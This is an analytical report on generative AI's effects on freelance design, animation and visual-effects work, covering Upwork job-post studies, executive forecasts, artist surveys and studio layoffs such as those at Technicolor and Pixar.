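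### Separating AI from a general slump

Freelance job posts fell after mid-2022 even for work that image generators could not do, so a fall in design posts is weak evidence by itself that the generators reduced demand. Difference-in-differences studies therefore compare the change in an affected category with the change in an unaffected one over the same period.

Suppose clients post 1,000 3D modelling jobs a week before image generators appear and 750 a week a year later. Over the same year, posts for video editing, which the early image generators could not do, fall 10%, from 400 to 360. Without AI, 3D modelling posts would presumably have fallen 10% too, to 900. The actual figure of 750 is 17% below that.

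This comparison works only if the two categories would have moved together without AI, which researchers check by looking at earlier months. It also assumes that AI did not affect demand for video editing. If cheap generated images led clients to order more videos, and video posts would otherwise have dropped to 320, the right benchmark for 3D posts is 800 and the loss is only 6%.

### Design and 3D jobs after image generators

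Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025) applied this method to a leading global platform, which they do not name. In *Who is AI replacing?*, published in *Management Science*, they report that posts for image creation fell by 17% after image generators appeared.

For a 2024 working paper, Demirci, Hannane and Zhu collected about 1.4 million job posts from July 2021 to July 2023 and grouped them by the skills that clients asked for. Graphic design and 3D modelling were the affected group, and data entry, video services and audio services, which they call manual-intensive work, were the comparison group. They took the logarithm of the weekly number of posts in each category in each of 61 countries and compared the averages before and after 20 July 2022, around Midjourney's public release.

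| Category | Average log of weekly posts, before | After | Change | Share of all posts, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphic design | 3.05 | 2.69 | −0.36 | 22.15% | 24.29% |
| 3D modelling | 1.81 | 1.49 | −0.32 | 5.45% | 5.95% |
| Data entry | 2.13 | 1.88 | −0.25 | 8.45% | 8.82% |
| Video services | 1.31 | 1.17 | −0.14 | 2.86% | 3.63% |
| Audio services | 0.64 | 0.57 | −0.07 | 0.87% | 1.06% |

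Posts for graphic design and 3D modelling fell by 17% relative to the other three categories. The average change in log posts was −0.34 for these two categories and −0.153 for the other three, a difference of −0.187, and $e^{-0.187} \approx 0.83$. The relative fall was 18% for graphic design and 16% for 3D modelling.

Several checks support the result. The two groups moved in parallel before July 2022, and Demirci and colleagues found no effect when they tested a false starting date of January 2022. They still found a fall of about 13% when they used only data from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

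The size of the effect is much less certain, because it depends on which type of work is used for comparison. The estimated fall in design and 3D posts is about 9% compared with data entry alone and about 24% compared with audio services alone. Demirci and colleagues tried four statistical methods, and one of them gave a fall in 3D modelling posts of less than 3%, too small to distinguish from zero.

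Design and 3D posts overall fell by only about 1% relative to comparison jobs, from 2.27 posts for every comparison job before July 2022 to 2.24 afterwards. The main estimate, a 17% fall, gives every country and category equal weight, so a country with five 3D jobs a week counts as much as one with five hundred. It therefore describes the average country and category, while the 1% describes the total number of posts, which matters more for how many artists had work. Demirci and colleagues also ran a model designed for counts, which gives a 12% fall.

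Job posts also don't measure hiring directly, because clients awarded as few as 25% of the jobs they posted. A drop in posts may partly reflect clients who would never have hired anyone.

### What happened to the freelancers themselves

Hui and colleagues tracked the jobs and earnings of about 81,000 Upwork freelancers from January 2022 to April 2023. After image generators appeared, freelancers in design, image editing and art started 2.1% fewer jobs a month and earned 5.2% less, relative to freelancers in less affected occupations. The average freelancer in the sample earned about $200 a month on the platform, so a 5.2% drop is about $10 a month.

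The 2.1% probably understates the loss. Most freelancers start no job in a typical month, so Hui and colleagues used a scale that allows for zeros but doesn't convert neatly into percentages. For writers after ChatGPT's release, the fall was 2% on the same scale, but a writer's chance of starting any job in a given month fell by about a tenth. The sample also leaves out freelancers who had closed their accounts by April 2023.

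They dated the effect from April 2022, when OpenAI had opened DALL-E 2 only to a waiting list. That leaves at most four months of earlier data to show that designers and other freelancers were following the same trend. But comparing the designers with their own results from the previous year gave similar or larger losses.

Designers with high past earnings, a high hourly rate or Upwork's "Top Rated" badge did no better than others, and some estimates suggest that they did worse. Perhaps weaker freelancers gained more from the new tools, or experienced ones kept their prices up while a cheap substitute appeared. Many of the differences were too noisy to be sure of, so the Brookings article goes beyond the paper's evidence when it states flatly that skilled freelancers were hit harder.

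Newer data show clients paying less attention to experience. *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026) followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers and their 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. It scored each freelancer's trade for exposure, an estimate of how much of the work AI could speed up. After ChatGPT's release, contracts in the most exposed trades fell 7.0% relative to unexposed ones, and over the last four quarters the gap was 9.6%.

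In exposed trades, contracts also depended less on a freelancer's education, experience and ratings, and more on price. By the last four quarters, demand had shifted towards cheaper freelancers. The evidence for that shift is weaker, because when Siddiq and Zhang randomly shuffled the exposure scores among trades, about one shuffle in eight gave a shift at least as large.

These percentages are of little use for judging the effect on animators, because the index measures the share of tasks that a text model could do in half the time. Translation scores 0.80 and animation and motion graphics 0.05, so the estimate for an animator is a sixteenth of the estimate for a translator, or less than 0.5%. Graphic design scores zero, which puts graphic designers in the unexposed comparison group. If image generators took some of their work, that group also lost work to AI, and the 7.0% estimate is too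 low.

### Video and animation

Chin, Kala and colleagues (2026) give the best recent breakdown of creative work on Upwork in *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*. They work for OpenAI, which sells AI tools, and Upwork, which earns its money from freelance hiring. They found that job posts for video and animation grew by about a third relative to the whole marketplace between early 2023 and late 2025.

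The category's share of posts kept growing in 2026, but the total number of jobs posted on Upwork fell by 19.1% in the first half of the year, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu (2026). If that figure is relative to the first half of 2025, the number of posts in each category changed roughly as follows.

| Category on Upwork | Share of posts, first half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Implied change in number of posts |
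|---|---|---|---|
| Video and animation | 8.60% | 9.98% | −6% |
| 3D modelling and CAD | 1.30% | 1.34% | −17% |
| Graphic, editorial and presentation design | 10.61% | 10.47% | −20% |
| Art and illustration | 1.24% | 1.10% | −28% |

Video and animation posts fell least and illustration posts fell most. The size of each fall depends on a second-hand figure of 19.1% for the marketplace's overall decline, but the order doesn't. If the marketplace had shrunk by less than about 14%, the number of video posts would have risen.

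*Dream machine* (2026), a book on AI and the creative economy, reports that AI video tools changed faster than those for any other medium between October 2025 and May 2026. Video and animation still gained share on Upwork between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, which suggests that video generators were not quickly replacing freelance editors. A client who generates ten clips still needs somebody to choose among them, cut them together and add sound. Chin and colleagues describe job posts that ask for this mixture of generated video, editing and motion graphics.

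The category covers both wedding videos and cartoons, so animation could have lost work while editing gained it. Social media companies also push clients to post more video, which would raise demand even without AI.

### Freelance rates

None of these studies reports rates for video editing separately, so the evidence on pay is indirect. Huxiu reports that Upwork's contracts for generative AI and creative production rose by 90% in the first quarter of 2026 from a year earlier, while average pay per contract fell by 13%. Total spending on this work therefore rose by about 65%. Pay per contract could have fallen because hourly rates fell or because clients bought smaller jobs.

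Chin and colleagues compared job posts that involve AI with other posts in the same category and month. Clients offered about 1.5% more per hour for the AI work and bought about 41% more hours of it in the first 90 days of a contract. These averages cover every kind of freelance work, including software.

A growing part of freelance work is correcting AI output. *AI Slop Cleanup Job Listings Up 87%, Report Says* (Southern, 2026) relays a Guardian report that listings for this work rose by 87% and that freelancers complain of low offers. Freelancers interviewed for *From Producing to Validating* (Rajpal, 2026), a study still in progress, described the same problem. They said clients try AI first, then hire someone to correct the result for less than they once paid for original work. Correction can take longer than the client expects, as the studio with 15 artists fixing AI shots found.

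A freelancer can lose income even if the hourly rate stays the same. In a hypothetical case, an editor used to charge $400 for a short film that took ten hours. The client now sends a generated version and offers $120 to fix it, expecting three hours of work. At the client's estimate, the rate is still $40 an hour, but the job pays $280 less. If the repairs take six hours, the editor earns only $20 an hour.

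Studio layoffs can also lower freelance rates, even without AI, because some laid-off artists start bidding on platforms, and more bidders for the same jobs push prices down. Hui and colleagues could not separate this effect from a fall in demand.

Demand for beginners' work seems to have fallen most. According to Huxiu, entry-level posts on Upwork fell by 29.3% in the first half of 2026, and Upwork's managers told investors that AI was hurting contracts of $500 or less. Such contracts might include logo design. In *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), a graphic designer and video editor in Bangladesh said that a logo used to take three to five days and that AI now makes one in 15 minutes.

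### How far the results carry over to film and television

The clients in Demirci and colleagues' sample are very different from film studios and streaming services. About 542,000 clients published 1.2 million job posts over two years, or just over two each. The median post had a maximum budget of $168, which would pay a staff effects artist in America for about three and a half hours.

Losses on freelance platforms probably overstate what vendor studios experienced in 2022 and 2023. A café that needs a poster can accept an image with a slightly odd hand, and probably won't have a lawyer check it. Film images have to match neighbouring shots, satisfy the director's notes and pass legal checks, which slows the use of AI.

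The study's job categories also fit film work poorly. Demirci and colleagues list the ten most common skills in each category, and the 3D modelling list includes building architecture, interior design and the engineering programs AutoCAD and Solidworks. Most of those clients probably weren't hiring for film, so the result for 3D modelling can't serve as an estimate for film artists. Animation appears mainly under video services, alongside video editing and YouTube, so the study treats most animators as part of the unaffected group. If image generators had already taken some animation work by 2023, the study would understate the loss in design.

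Contract length also matters. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) summarises research by Teutloff and colleagues, who found that demand for writing and translation fell most sharply for short jobs. An effects artist on a six-month contract does many tasks, including some that AI can't do, so the employer has to find another way to get those done or keep the artist.

The studies that date the effect of image generators stop in 2023, before most video generators reached the public, so they cannot rule out a larger effect on film work from later tools.

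The platform results may apply most closely to effects artists who work in advertising, because brands buy short, cheap videos and some effects studios depend on that work. Lucas Vandenberg, whose agency makes AI video for more than 220 brands, told Moneywise in *'They'll continue to pay'* that some spots used to need a shoot, actors and an editing team, and that this work "is already gone". His agency sells the AI replacement, so he has a reason to exaggerate, and the article gives no figures for the artists affected.

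### Concept and storyboard artists

Writers and producers are starting to use AI for drawings that help them sell a project, before there is any money to make it. Moneywise describes a talk by the screenwriters Paul Tamasy and Eric Johnson, who said they had used AI to make sample material for pitches, with the permission of the actors whose likenesses appeared. An actress in the audience asked why they didn't hire actors, storyboard artists and a small crew. They answered that they would have to pay a whole team before anyone had financed the project. (The account comes from Mariana Gomez, a writer and producer who was there.)

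The practice seems to be spreading. Barmack's *'Show' Biz* describes new tools that turn a script into pictures so that buyers can see what the writer imagines. Adobe (2026), which sells such tools, reports that pitch deadlines for creative workers in general have shrunk from weeks to days. A storyboard artist can rarely draw a whole sequence in that time, so a client willing to pay for storyboards may not have time to commission them.

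Artists lose commissions when a producer who always paid for pitch drawings generates them instead, but not when a writer uses generated images in a pitch that would otherwise have had only a script.

Better pitches made with AI might create work for artists later. In a hypothetical example, a producer pays artists $5,000 for drawings for each of ten pitches, and one pitch wins financing and leads to $60,000 of concept and storyboard work. The artists earn $110,000 in total. If the producer uses AI for the pitch drawings instead, they earn only the $60,000. If the better pitches also win financing for a second project with the same amount of work, they earn $120,000.

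AI-generated pitch images can help one producer win financing, but they are unlikely to help all producers at once. Streaming services and film studios decide how much to order mainly from their budgets, and they have been ordering less since 2022. If every pitch has polished images, buyers will see better-looking pitches but finance about as many as before. Artists would then lose the pitch commissions and gain nothing in return.

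A funded production still needs designs that other departments can build from, and according to the Auckland interviews, AI drafts did not provide them. Creative Bloq's *AI was supposed to make artists' work easier* describes a related problem in video games. Many studios still hire concept artists, but some of those artists say AI has made the job harder and less satisfying. The article attributes this to a misunderstanding of what concept art is for. A generated picture of a spaceship, for example, can look finished before anyone has decided where the door goes.

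Nobody publishes a count of concept and storyboard commissions from film producers. The employer survey leaves out the self-employed. Upwork's art and illustration category is a poor substitute because it also includes work such as book illustrations and portraits for private clients.

Union membership is a rough indicator of demand. The Art Directors Guild, which represents concept and storyboard artists in Hollywood along with art directors and set designers, had 3,492 members in 2022 and 2,966 in 2025, according to California Globe. This 15% fall is about half the percentage fall in American film and video production jobs between May 2022 and May 2025. That doesn't show that guild members kept their work better than others, because members can keep paying dues through months without a job. The total also combines people who draw with people who design sets.

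## What executives forecast and what artists report

Nobody counts most of the commissions that artists lose, so headlines about AI and film jobs are usually based on surveys of what managers expect or what artists have experienced. Managers know their own plans but can misjudge both the tools and the market. Artists can report what they earn, though they seldom learn why a job went elsewhere.

### The forecast of 118,500 jobs

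One of the best-known forecasts comes from CVL Economics' *Future Unscripted* (2024). CVL, a consultancy, estimated that generative AI would "disrupt" 203,800 American entertainment jobs by 2026, including 118,500 in film, television and animation. The Animation Guild commissioned the work with the Concept Art Association, the Human Artistry Campaign and the National Cartoonists Society Foundation. The guild planned to use the results in its contract talks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Which entertainment jobs are most likely to be disrupted by AI?*

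A union preparing to bargain over AI benefits from a high estimate of the jobs affected, but the survey's answers came from managers. CVL questioned 300 of them between 17 November and 22 December 2023, starting eight days after the actors' strike ended. They were split almost evenly among top executives, senior executives and middle managers. Two-thirds worked at companies with at least 250 staff, so small vendor studios had little influence on the result.

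CVL asked each manager whether AI would lead their division to consolidate job titles, replace them or do neither over the next three years. It also asked what percentage of jobs this would affect. It used the answers to calculate a "displacement score" for each industry, then combined the scores with employment statistics, job advertisements and data on the skills each occupation needs. The result for film, television and animation was 21.4% of 555,000 jobs.

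CVL describes the components of its score but gives no formula, and very different answers could produce the same score. If 64% of managers expected changes, and those managers expected them to affect a third of jobs on average, multiplying the two figures would give a score of about 21%. The score would also be about 21% if every manager expected changes to about a fifth of jobs.

| Industry group | Managers asked | Firms using or planning generative AI | Jobs in 2023 | Jobs "disrupted" by 2026 | Share |
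|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film, television and animation | 150 | 68.7% | 555,000 | 118,500 | 21.4% |
| Games | 60 | 86.7% | 390,500 | 52,400 | 13.4% |
| Music and sound recording | 60 | 53.3% | 21,300 | 1,800 | 8.4% |
| All entertainment, including publishing | 300 | 72% | about 1,270,000 | 203,800 | 16.1% |

The 150 film and television managers include 30 from radio and television broadcasting. The forecast's base of 555,000 jobs is more than twice the 249,600 that the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted in film and video production in May 2023, so it must include other businesses. The forecast turned managers' guesses about single divisions into a percentage of all these jobs, including kinds of jobs that effects and animation studios don't have.

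Games companies had adopted AI the most, yet their managers expected much less disruption than film managers did. The forecast therefore reflects managers' expectations more than their use of the tools. Film managers may have been gloomier because their industry had just been through months of strikes and was cutting orders.

### What "disrupted" means

CVL counts a job as disrupted if AI affects enough of its tasks for an employer to consolidate, replace or eliminate it. CVL says that 204,000 disrupted jobs do not necessarily mean 204,000 lost jobs, but elsewhere it calls the same jobs "displaced" or "adversely affected". The estimate leaves out new jobs that AI might create, although 94% of the managers expected new roles or titles. It also leaves out freelancers, so CVL thought the true number of displaced jobs was probably much higher.

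If AI disrupts 21 jobs at a studio with 100 staff, the studio might keep all 21 people and give them different tasks. It might merge the 21 jobs into 11 and lose ten people, or dismiss all 21 and hire 15 others to run the new tools, a net loss of six. CVL's forecast would be equally correct in all three cases, so counting lost jobs cannot show whether it was right.

Jobs lost for reasons other than AI can also make the forecast look accurate. Employment in film and video production fell by 26% between May 2023 and February 2026. The fall was 17% if measured from November 2023, when CVL began its survey and the strikes had already emptied many studios. Both figures are close to the forecast 21.4%, but most of the fall came from cancelled orders and work that moved away.

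No official survey counts the jobs that AI has changed, so the forecast can't be properly tested. The available evidence suggests slower change than the managers expected. Otis College's interviewees reported no entire role lost to AI, and ProdPro's executives planned to use it on only about a third of their 2026 projects. The forecast could still turn out to be roughly right if "disrupted" is read loosely enough to include any job in which many tasks have changed.

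Three-quarters of the managers in the same survey said generative AI had already "supported the elimination, reduction, or consolidation of jobs" in their division. But only 25% of the companies had an AI programme in place, and another 47% were planning one or at an early stage. Even if all of those companies had cut jobs with the help of AI, the total would be 72%, still short of three-quarters. Among the companies with a programme or plans for one, only 36% reported that AI had reduced the need for certain skills.

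The 75% figure is poor evidence that AI had led to job losses at three-quarters of these companies by the end of 2023. Some managers may have counted staff who used ChatGPT without a formal programme, and others may have been thinking of cuts still to come. "Supported" is also vague, and a manager could choose it for a layoff with mainly financial causes.

CVL also asked which occupations were at risk. About a third of the film and television managers named 3D modellers and sound editors, a quarter named compositors, and 15% named storyboard artists and animators. These percentages don't measure how many jobs would be lost. If a third of managers each lost one modeller in ten, the industry would lose about 3% of its modellers. Adam Fowler, a founding partner of CVL, told the Los Angeles Times that managers may have worried less about writers and actors because both groups had just won contract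 protections.

CVL's published list of the film and television tasks that managers expected AI to affect omits rotoscoping and clean-up, the visual effects tasks where AI tools have become most reliable.

### Katzenberg's 90%

Jeffrey Katzenberg ran DreamWorks Animation and is now a founding partner of the investment firm WndrCo. On 9 November 2023 he told a Bloomberg conference in Singapore that a "world-class" animated film used to take 500 artists five years. "I don't think it will take 10% of that three years from now," he said, as quoted in Cartoon Brew's *AI Will Cut Animation Labor And Production Time By 90%*.

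He did not say what the 10% referred to. Five hundred artists working for five years is 2,500 artist-years. If he meant 10% of the total labor, the film would take 250 artist-years, or 100 artists working for two and a half years. If he meant 10% of both the number of artists and the number of years, it would take 50 artists six months, which is 25 artist-years, a cut of 99%.

Cartoon Brew took Jeffrey Katzenberg's 90% forecast to be about labour and time, while TheWrap's *Jeffrey Katzenberg Says Animated Films Costs Could Plummet 90% With AI* and Bloomberg's *AI will cut cost of animated films by 90%, Jeff Katzenberg says* (2023) referred to cost in their headlines. A 90% cut in artists' labour would reduce a film's cost by only 54% if their pay made up 60% of the budget and nothing else changed.

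The forecast's three years ended on 9 November 2026, and it looks wrong. In September, *Katzenberg On AI In Animation, Artist Jobs, And Compensation* (Lang, 2026) had already grouped it with other inaccurate predictions. In October, executives from Sony Pictures Imageworks, Industrial Light & Magic, Skydance Animation and four other companies discussed AI at the View Conference in Turin. Lang reported that they generally described it as part of a broader change, not as an immediate replacement for established methods. Shawn Walsh of Cinesite said effects artists would be needed "for the foreseeable future" to manage the transition.

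Executives have good reason to reassure their staff at a public event, but a studio that could make a major film with a tenth of the usual labour would have a stronger incentive to tell its investors.

The forecast was about what making a film would take from late 2026 onwards, so it can't be fully tested until studios finish films they are starting now. If 100 artists began a film in November 2026 and needed two and a half years, they would finish in spring 2029. Animaj has made the closest claim so far, an 85% saving in production time, but for a children's series with simple characters.

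Katzenberg has money at stake. His firm WndrCo has backed Cartwheel, a start-up that makes AI tools for animating 3D characters, and he now plans an animation studio built around AI, according to *Forget Quibi; Jeffrey Katzenberg Is Launching a Next-Gen AI Animation Studio* (Waxman, 2026). If the studio publishes how many people work on its first film, and for how long, those figures will be a better test of the forecast than anything available now.

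In a September 2026 essay, Katzenberg repeated his forecast of lower costs. He also told Waxman that if costs fall, more films will get made and "there will be more jobs". If labour per film fell by 90%, total jobs would rise only if studios made more than ten times as many films. Edmery provisionally counted 172 animated cinema films worldwide in 2024, so studios would have to make more than 1,700 a year of similar size. Cinemas could hardly show that many, and streaming services have been ordering less animation since 2021.

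Katzenberg's historical example is little comfort to people already in the trade. When cinemas installed recorded sound, he wrote, the musicians who had accompanied silent films lost their work and "those pit jobs did not come back". He argued that sound later created new kinds of work, such as sound design. The musicians who had lost their jobs did not necessarily get that work.

### What visual artists reported

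Jiang, Taylor and Agnew (2026), in *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*, surveyed 378 artists between October 2025 and January 2026. The survey was open to anyone who identified as a professional visual artist or had earned any income from visual art, so respondents included illustrators, graphic designers and tattoo artists as well as animators and 3D artists. The published percentages do not separate these occupations. About three-quarters of respondents made their living mainly from art, and 218 lived in the United States.

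The researchers recruited 35 participants through a professional convention and artists they trusted. The other 343 came from social media and had to send evidence of their work, such as a portfolio. This confirmed that they were artists, but did not verify the losses of work or income they reported.

| What artists said about generative AI | Share |
|---|---|
| It has reduced their opportunities to earn | 90% |
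| They compete with it | 80% |
| It has made their job or client base less secure | 75% |
| It has disrupted their employment or business | 61% |
| It has weakened their own bargaining power | 57% |
| It has reduced their income | 54% |
| Clients or employers now expect work sooner | 33% |

Fewer artists reported negative effects on the things they can observe most directly. Ninety per cent reported fewer opportunities, which they have to infer from offers they didn't receive. Income is easier to observe, and 54% reported that theirs was lower, while 43% saw no effect. Deadlines are easier still to observe because the client states them. One artist in three reported shorter deadlines, and 65% reported no change.

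Even the answers about income depend partly on judgement, because artists know when their income has fallen but have to decide whether AI was responsible.

The artists who took part also had unusually strong views. Of those who answered, 99% disliked generative AI and 85% never used it in their work. The first author, an illustrator, recruited through personal contacts on Bluesky, Instagram and similar sites. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that presenting the survey as a study of AI's effects on the workplace may have attracted people with bad experiences.

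A survey can greatly overstate disruption if the artists affected are more likely to respond. Suppose AI has disrupted the work of 30% of visual artists, and 30% of those artists respond, compared with 10% of the others. Out of every 1,000 artists, 90 of the 300 affected and 70 of the 700 unaffected would respond, so 56% of respondents would report disruption.

The sample could also miss some of the worst cases, because artists who have left the field are less likely to go to art conventions or follow other illustrators online.

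The accounts of working conditions are more useful for film than the percentages. Roughly a third of the artists said their employers or clients encouraged them to use AI, a third said they were discouraged from using it, and a third said neither. Encouragement came mostly from companies with employees, while discouragement came mostly from freelancers' clients, who worried about copyright, quality and reputation. An artist at a vendor studio is in a position closer to that of the employees. One animator and illustrator said the encouragement was so strong "that it feels mandatory".

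### Animators and other film workers

In a 2024 poll, the research company HarrisX asked entertainment workers which jobs AI would affect within two years. According to Cartoon Brew's summary of Luminate's report, 55% expected a "major impact" on animators and 50% on visual effects artists, compared with 16% for make-up artists. Respondents were often judging occupations other than their own. "Major impact" could mean faster work, new software or a different job, so the poll can't be checked against job losses.

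In CVL's survey, only 15% of film and television managers thought animators' jobs were vulnerable. Managers may have known more about their own plans, or been less willing to admit to them. The questions also differed. HarrisX asked about any major impact, while CVL asked about consolidating or replacing particular jobs.

The Animation Guild set up an AI task force in April 2023 to collect members' concerns, study the tools and report its findings. However, the job figures on the task force's page come from the CVL survey, so they describe what managers expected, not what members had experienced. In its summary, the guild is blunter than the survey, saying that executives are embracing AI "to the detriment of creative workers".

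For *You Need to Embrace It*, an undergraduate dissertation at the University of Leeds, Gaskell (2025) interviewed only seven people who make animation in Britain, some junior and some senior. None said AI had replaced their role, but several expected it to replace junior roles. One manager, Joel, predicted "quite a significant level of replacement in five years".

Gaskell found her first interviewees through her stepfather, who employs them, and they suggested others. She reports that they seemed comfortable and that the connection had little influence on their answers. Recruiting this way still affects who could appear in the study, because animators whom AI had pushed out of a studio would not be on its staff. People still working there might also hesitate to criticise how it uses AI.

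Even among these seven, experiences differed by seniority. The senior staff felt safe, largely because they deal with clients. Tom, a freelance junior animator who had been out of work for about a year, thought AI could already do the layout work that made up their current job. But neither Tom nor another interviewee, Lee, blamed AI alone. Tom also described too many artists competing for too few jobs, and Lee described five turbulent years of "feast and famine".

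Emma, another interviewee, expected beginners to lose their training along with the junior work. CVL reached the same conclusion from its survey of managers. Managers and artists have opposite interests, which makes their agreement somewhat more credible, but they agree mostly about the future, and this does not show how many junior jobs have already gone.

### Why artists rarely know the cause

A London compositor might lose three contracts in a year for different reasons. A streaming service cancels the first series, the producer of the second sends its effects work to Sydney for the tax credit, and the third studio hires four compositors instead of five because a new AI tool has shortened the work. In each case, the compositor doesn't get a call. If a survey then asks whether AI has reduced their opportunities, they might blame it for all three losses or for none, depending on what they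 have been reading.

Managers know more about why they hired four people, but they don't know everything. A manager might sincerely blame a tight budget without knowing that expectations about AI had helped shrink it.

Surveys are much better at recording how artists' conditions have changed. Artists know the rate they were last offered, how many days they worked, the deadline, and whether the client sent a generated picture to work from. One 3D artist told Jiang and colleagues about having to start from clients' AI images. When a producer sends a generated draft and shortens the deadline, the artist's job changes whether or not the number of artists falls.

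Surveying the same artists every year would help more than recruiting more volunteers. Questions about days, rates and deadlines should come before any mention of AI, so that artists do not search their memories for its effects. Researchers could then compare artists whose clients use AI tools with artists whose clients forbid them. Jiang and colleagues surveyed their participants only once, at the end of 2025, when orders had been falling for three years.

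## What studios said when they cut jobs

Employers usually know more than artists about why a job ended, and they sometimes have to explain a cut to staff, courts or shareholders. The table lists some of the main cuts since 2023 at effects and animation studios and at the companies that own or hire them, plus two small cuts in Montreal.

| Date | Company | Jobs cut | Reason the company gave | Artists among them |
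|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | DreamWorks Animation | about 70 | Downturn, higher costs, strikes | Unknown; the cuts included office and technology staff |
| May 2024 | Pixar | 175 | Cost cutting, return to feature films | Unknown |
| February 2025 | Technicolor | most of about 4,500 | Pandemic, company split, writers' strike | Unknown |
| February 2025 | Outpost VFX, Montreal | 57 | "Economic" | Unknown |
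| February 2025 | ON Animation, Montreal | 27 | "Economic" | Unknown |
| April 2026 | Disney | about 1,000, fewer than 50 of them at Marvel | Streamlining | Some at Marvel; number disputed |
| July 2026 | Disney | several hundred, about 150 of them at Pixar | Managing resources | Unknown |
| October 2026 | Netflix | about 1,000 | Prioritising resources | None confirmed |
| Planned for early 2027 | Skydance | up to 8,000, unconfirmed | Merger savings, debt | Not announced |

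None of these employers said it cut artists because of AI. The DreamWorks figures come from TechYes' *DreamWorks Animation has laid off four percent of its staff* (2023), which repeats a report by the trade site Deadline.

### The collapse of Technicolor

Technicolor Group, based in Paris, owned the effects studio MPC, the advertising specialist The Mill, Mikros Animation and a business that made art for games companies. On Friday 21 February 2025 it warned its American staff that it might close. Over the weekend its chief executive, Caroline Parot, told employees that the group had filed for court protection in France because it could not find new investors. Thacker (2025), in *Technicolor Group begins to shut down operations*, thought the closure might be one of the most significant in the industry since Rhythm & Hues went bankrupt in 2013.

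In a memo that Cartoon Brew printed in full, Parot blamed a difficult recovery from the pandemic, a costly separation from the group's former parent company, and the writers' strike, which had slowed orders and left the group short of cash. She did not mention AI. The British administrators also blamed rising labour costs, according to Screen Daily.

The accounts support most of this. The British company's turnover fell 29% in 2023, from £123.3 million to £87.1 million, and its loss grew from £40.1 million to £52 million (Business Sale, 2025). The strike can't be the whole explanation, since the company was already losing £40 million in 2022. It also owed about £92 million to its main secured lender, according to City AM's *Technicolor*.

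India had by far the most staff:

| Country | Staff before the collapse | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| India | about 3,200 | Studios closed without paying February's wages |
| United States | about 460 | Studios closed, with 217 layoffs in California |
| Britain | about 440 | Administrators made most staff redundant |
| Canada | not published | Montreal office closed, with 169 layoffs |
| France | not published | Buyers took over most of the studios |

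Joseph Bell, who compiles the World Atlas and used to manage The Mill in Los Angeles, estimated the worldwide total at 4,500 job losses. Four months earlier, the Financial Times had put it at about 6,000. Deccan Herald reported close to 10,000, which is hard to reconcile with either figure.

Nobody has published a breakdown of the job losses between artists and office staff. A VFX Voice article on the Indian industry counts 2,000 effects and animation workers who lost their jobs in the collapse, while reports of total losses in India range from 2,700 to 3,000. If the 2,000 covers only India, up to a third of the people who lost jobs there worked on games or in support roles.

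Bell's estimates, which the job-advice channel Future Help reposted, also show that Technicolor lost almost as many jobs before its collapse as during it. MPC employed more than 5,000 people in late 2022 and about 2,200 two years later, with most of the decline in 2023. Mikros went from over 1,600 to under 700 during 2023, and The Mill shed about 330 jobs. These losses total roughly 4,000 jobs and drew far less attention than the closure.

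Bell points out that none of the other four largest effects studios shrank as Technicolor did. Framestore, Industrial Light & Magic and Wētā FX seem to have grown slightly. All of them faced the same strikes and could buy the same AI tools, so something particular to Technicolor must explain much of the difference. Its debts are an obvious candidate. According to Thacker, former staff on Reddit also blamed its managers and the way it bid for jobs.

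The figure of 4,500 also overstates how much work disappeared. Film studios still needed their unfinished shots, so some of the orders presumably went to rivals. More than 100 people from The Mill's American offices started a new company, Arc Creative, within days. Animation Magazine (2025) reports that the effects company Rodeo FX bought Mikros Animation in France, and that TransPerfect, which sells translation and AI services, bought the French businesses of The Mill and MPC's advertising arm.

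### Smaller studios and Quebec's official list

Small studios seldom explain layoffs publicly, but Quebec's government classifies collective layoff notices by reason. The Ministère de l'Emploi et de la Solidarité sociale's *Liste mensuelle des avis de licenciements collectifs* (2025) includes the February cuts at Outpost VFX and ON Animation, and the March list includes Technicolor's 169 job cuts. Officials classified all three as "economic" rather than "technological", a category they used in February for 78 jobs at the travel company Transat Tours.

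Officials assign the code based on what the employer wrote in the notice, so the code is only as accurate as the notice. A studio that lost a contract to a rival with better AI tools would probably describe a shortage of orders, and officials would code that as economic too.

Elsewhere the reasons were mostly financial. Aardman, the British studio behind *Wallace & Gromit*, cut 15% of its core staff in 2024 and said slow sales of one series had made it unprofitable, according to Cartoon Brew. Jellyfish Pictures, which animated *Dog Man*, closed in 2025 after financial trouble. Cartoon Brew's *Mexican Animation Crisis; Netflix’s AI Surge; ‘Avatar’s’ Two Token Theaters* reports that Ánima Estudios, one of Mexico's largest animation companies, paused production in July 2026 during a restructuring, with layoffs and allegations of unpaid wages.

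### Pixar puts a limit on labour

Pixar, which Disney owns, laid off 175 people, or 14% of its staff, in May 2024. In *Pixar cuts 14 percent of workforce, shifts focus back to feature films*, Pulliam-Moore described the layoffs as part of a cost-cutting plan by Bob Iger, then Disney's chief executive.

The second round of layoffs came on 21 July 2026, when *Toy Story 5* had taken $958 million in cinemas. *Pixar Lays Off Staffers as Toy Story 5 Nears $1 Billion Mark* (Taylor, 2026) cites an unnamed source who said 150 people at Pixar had lost their jobs. A Disney spokesperson said the company was continually evaluating "how we manage resources and reinvest".

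In *Pixar Hit By Disney Layoffs Amid ‘Long And Lean’ Production Shift* (Lang, 2026), a longtime employee attributed the layoffs to a new production model that limits each future Pixar film to 16,500 person-weeks of labour. Earlier films had taken between 18,500 and more than 20,000, so the limit cuts the labour per film by 11% to 18%, or a little more for the biggest films.

If Pixar made as many films as before, using 11% to 18% less labour in each would be about enough to account for the layoffs. The studio must have had about 1,250 staff before the 2024 round and 1,075 after it. If it hired nobody before the next round, losing another 150 was a cut of 14%.

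The budget limit fixes how much labour can go into a film, but not how the studio will manage with less. Pixar could write simpler scenes, revise them fewer times, keep a small crew busy for longer or use AI. Foley (2026), in *Toy Story 5 made $1 billion*, reports only that future Pixar films will need lower budgets. Hours per film will fall at Pixar because managers decided they would, whether or not AI helps staff meet the target.

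Judging by these numbers, Jeffrey Katzenberg seems to have greatly overstated how much labour films used to take. Five hundred artists working for five years would put in about 130,000 person-weeks, six or seven times as many as Pixar used before the limit. Part of the 90% saving he forecast may therefore come from this overestimate.

### Disney's other cuts and the Marvel rumour

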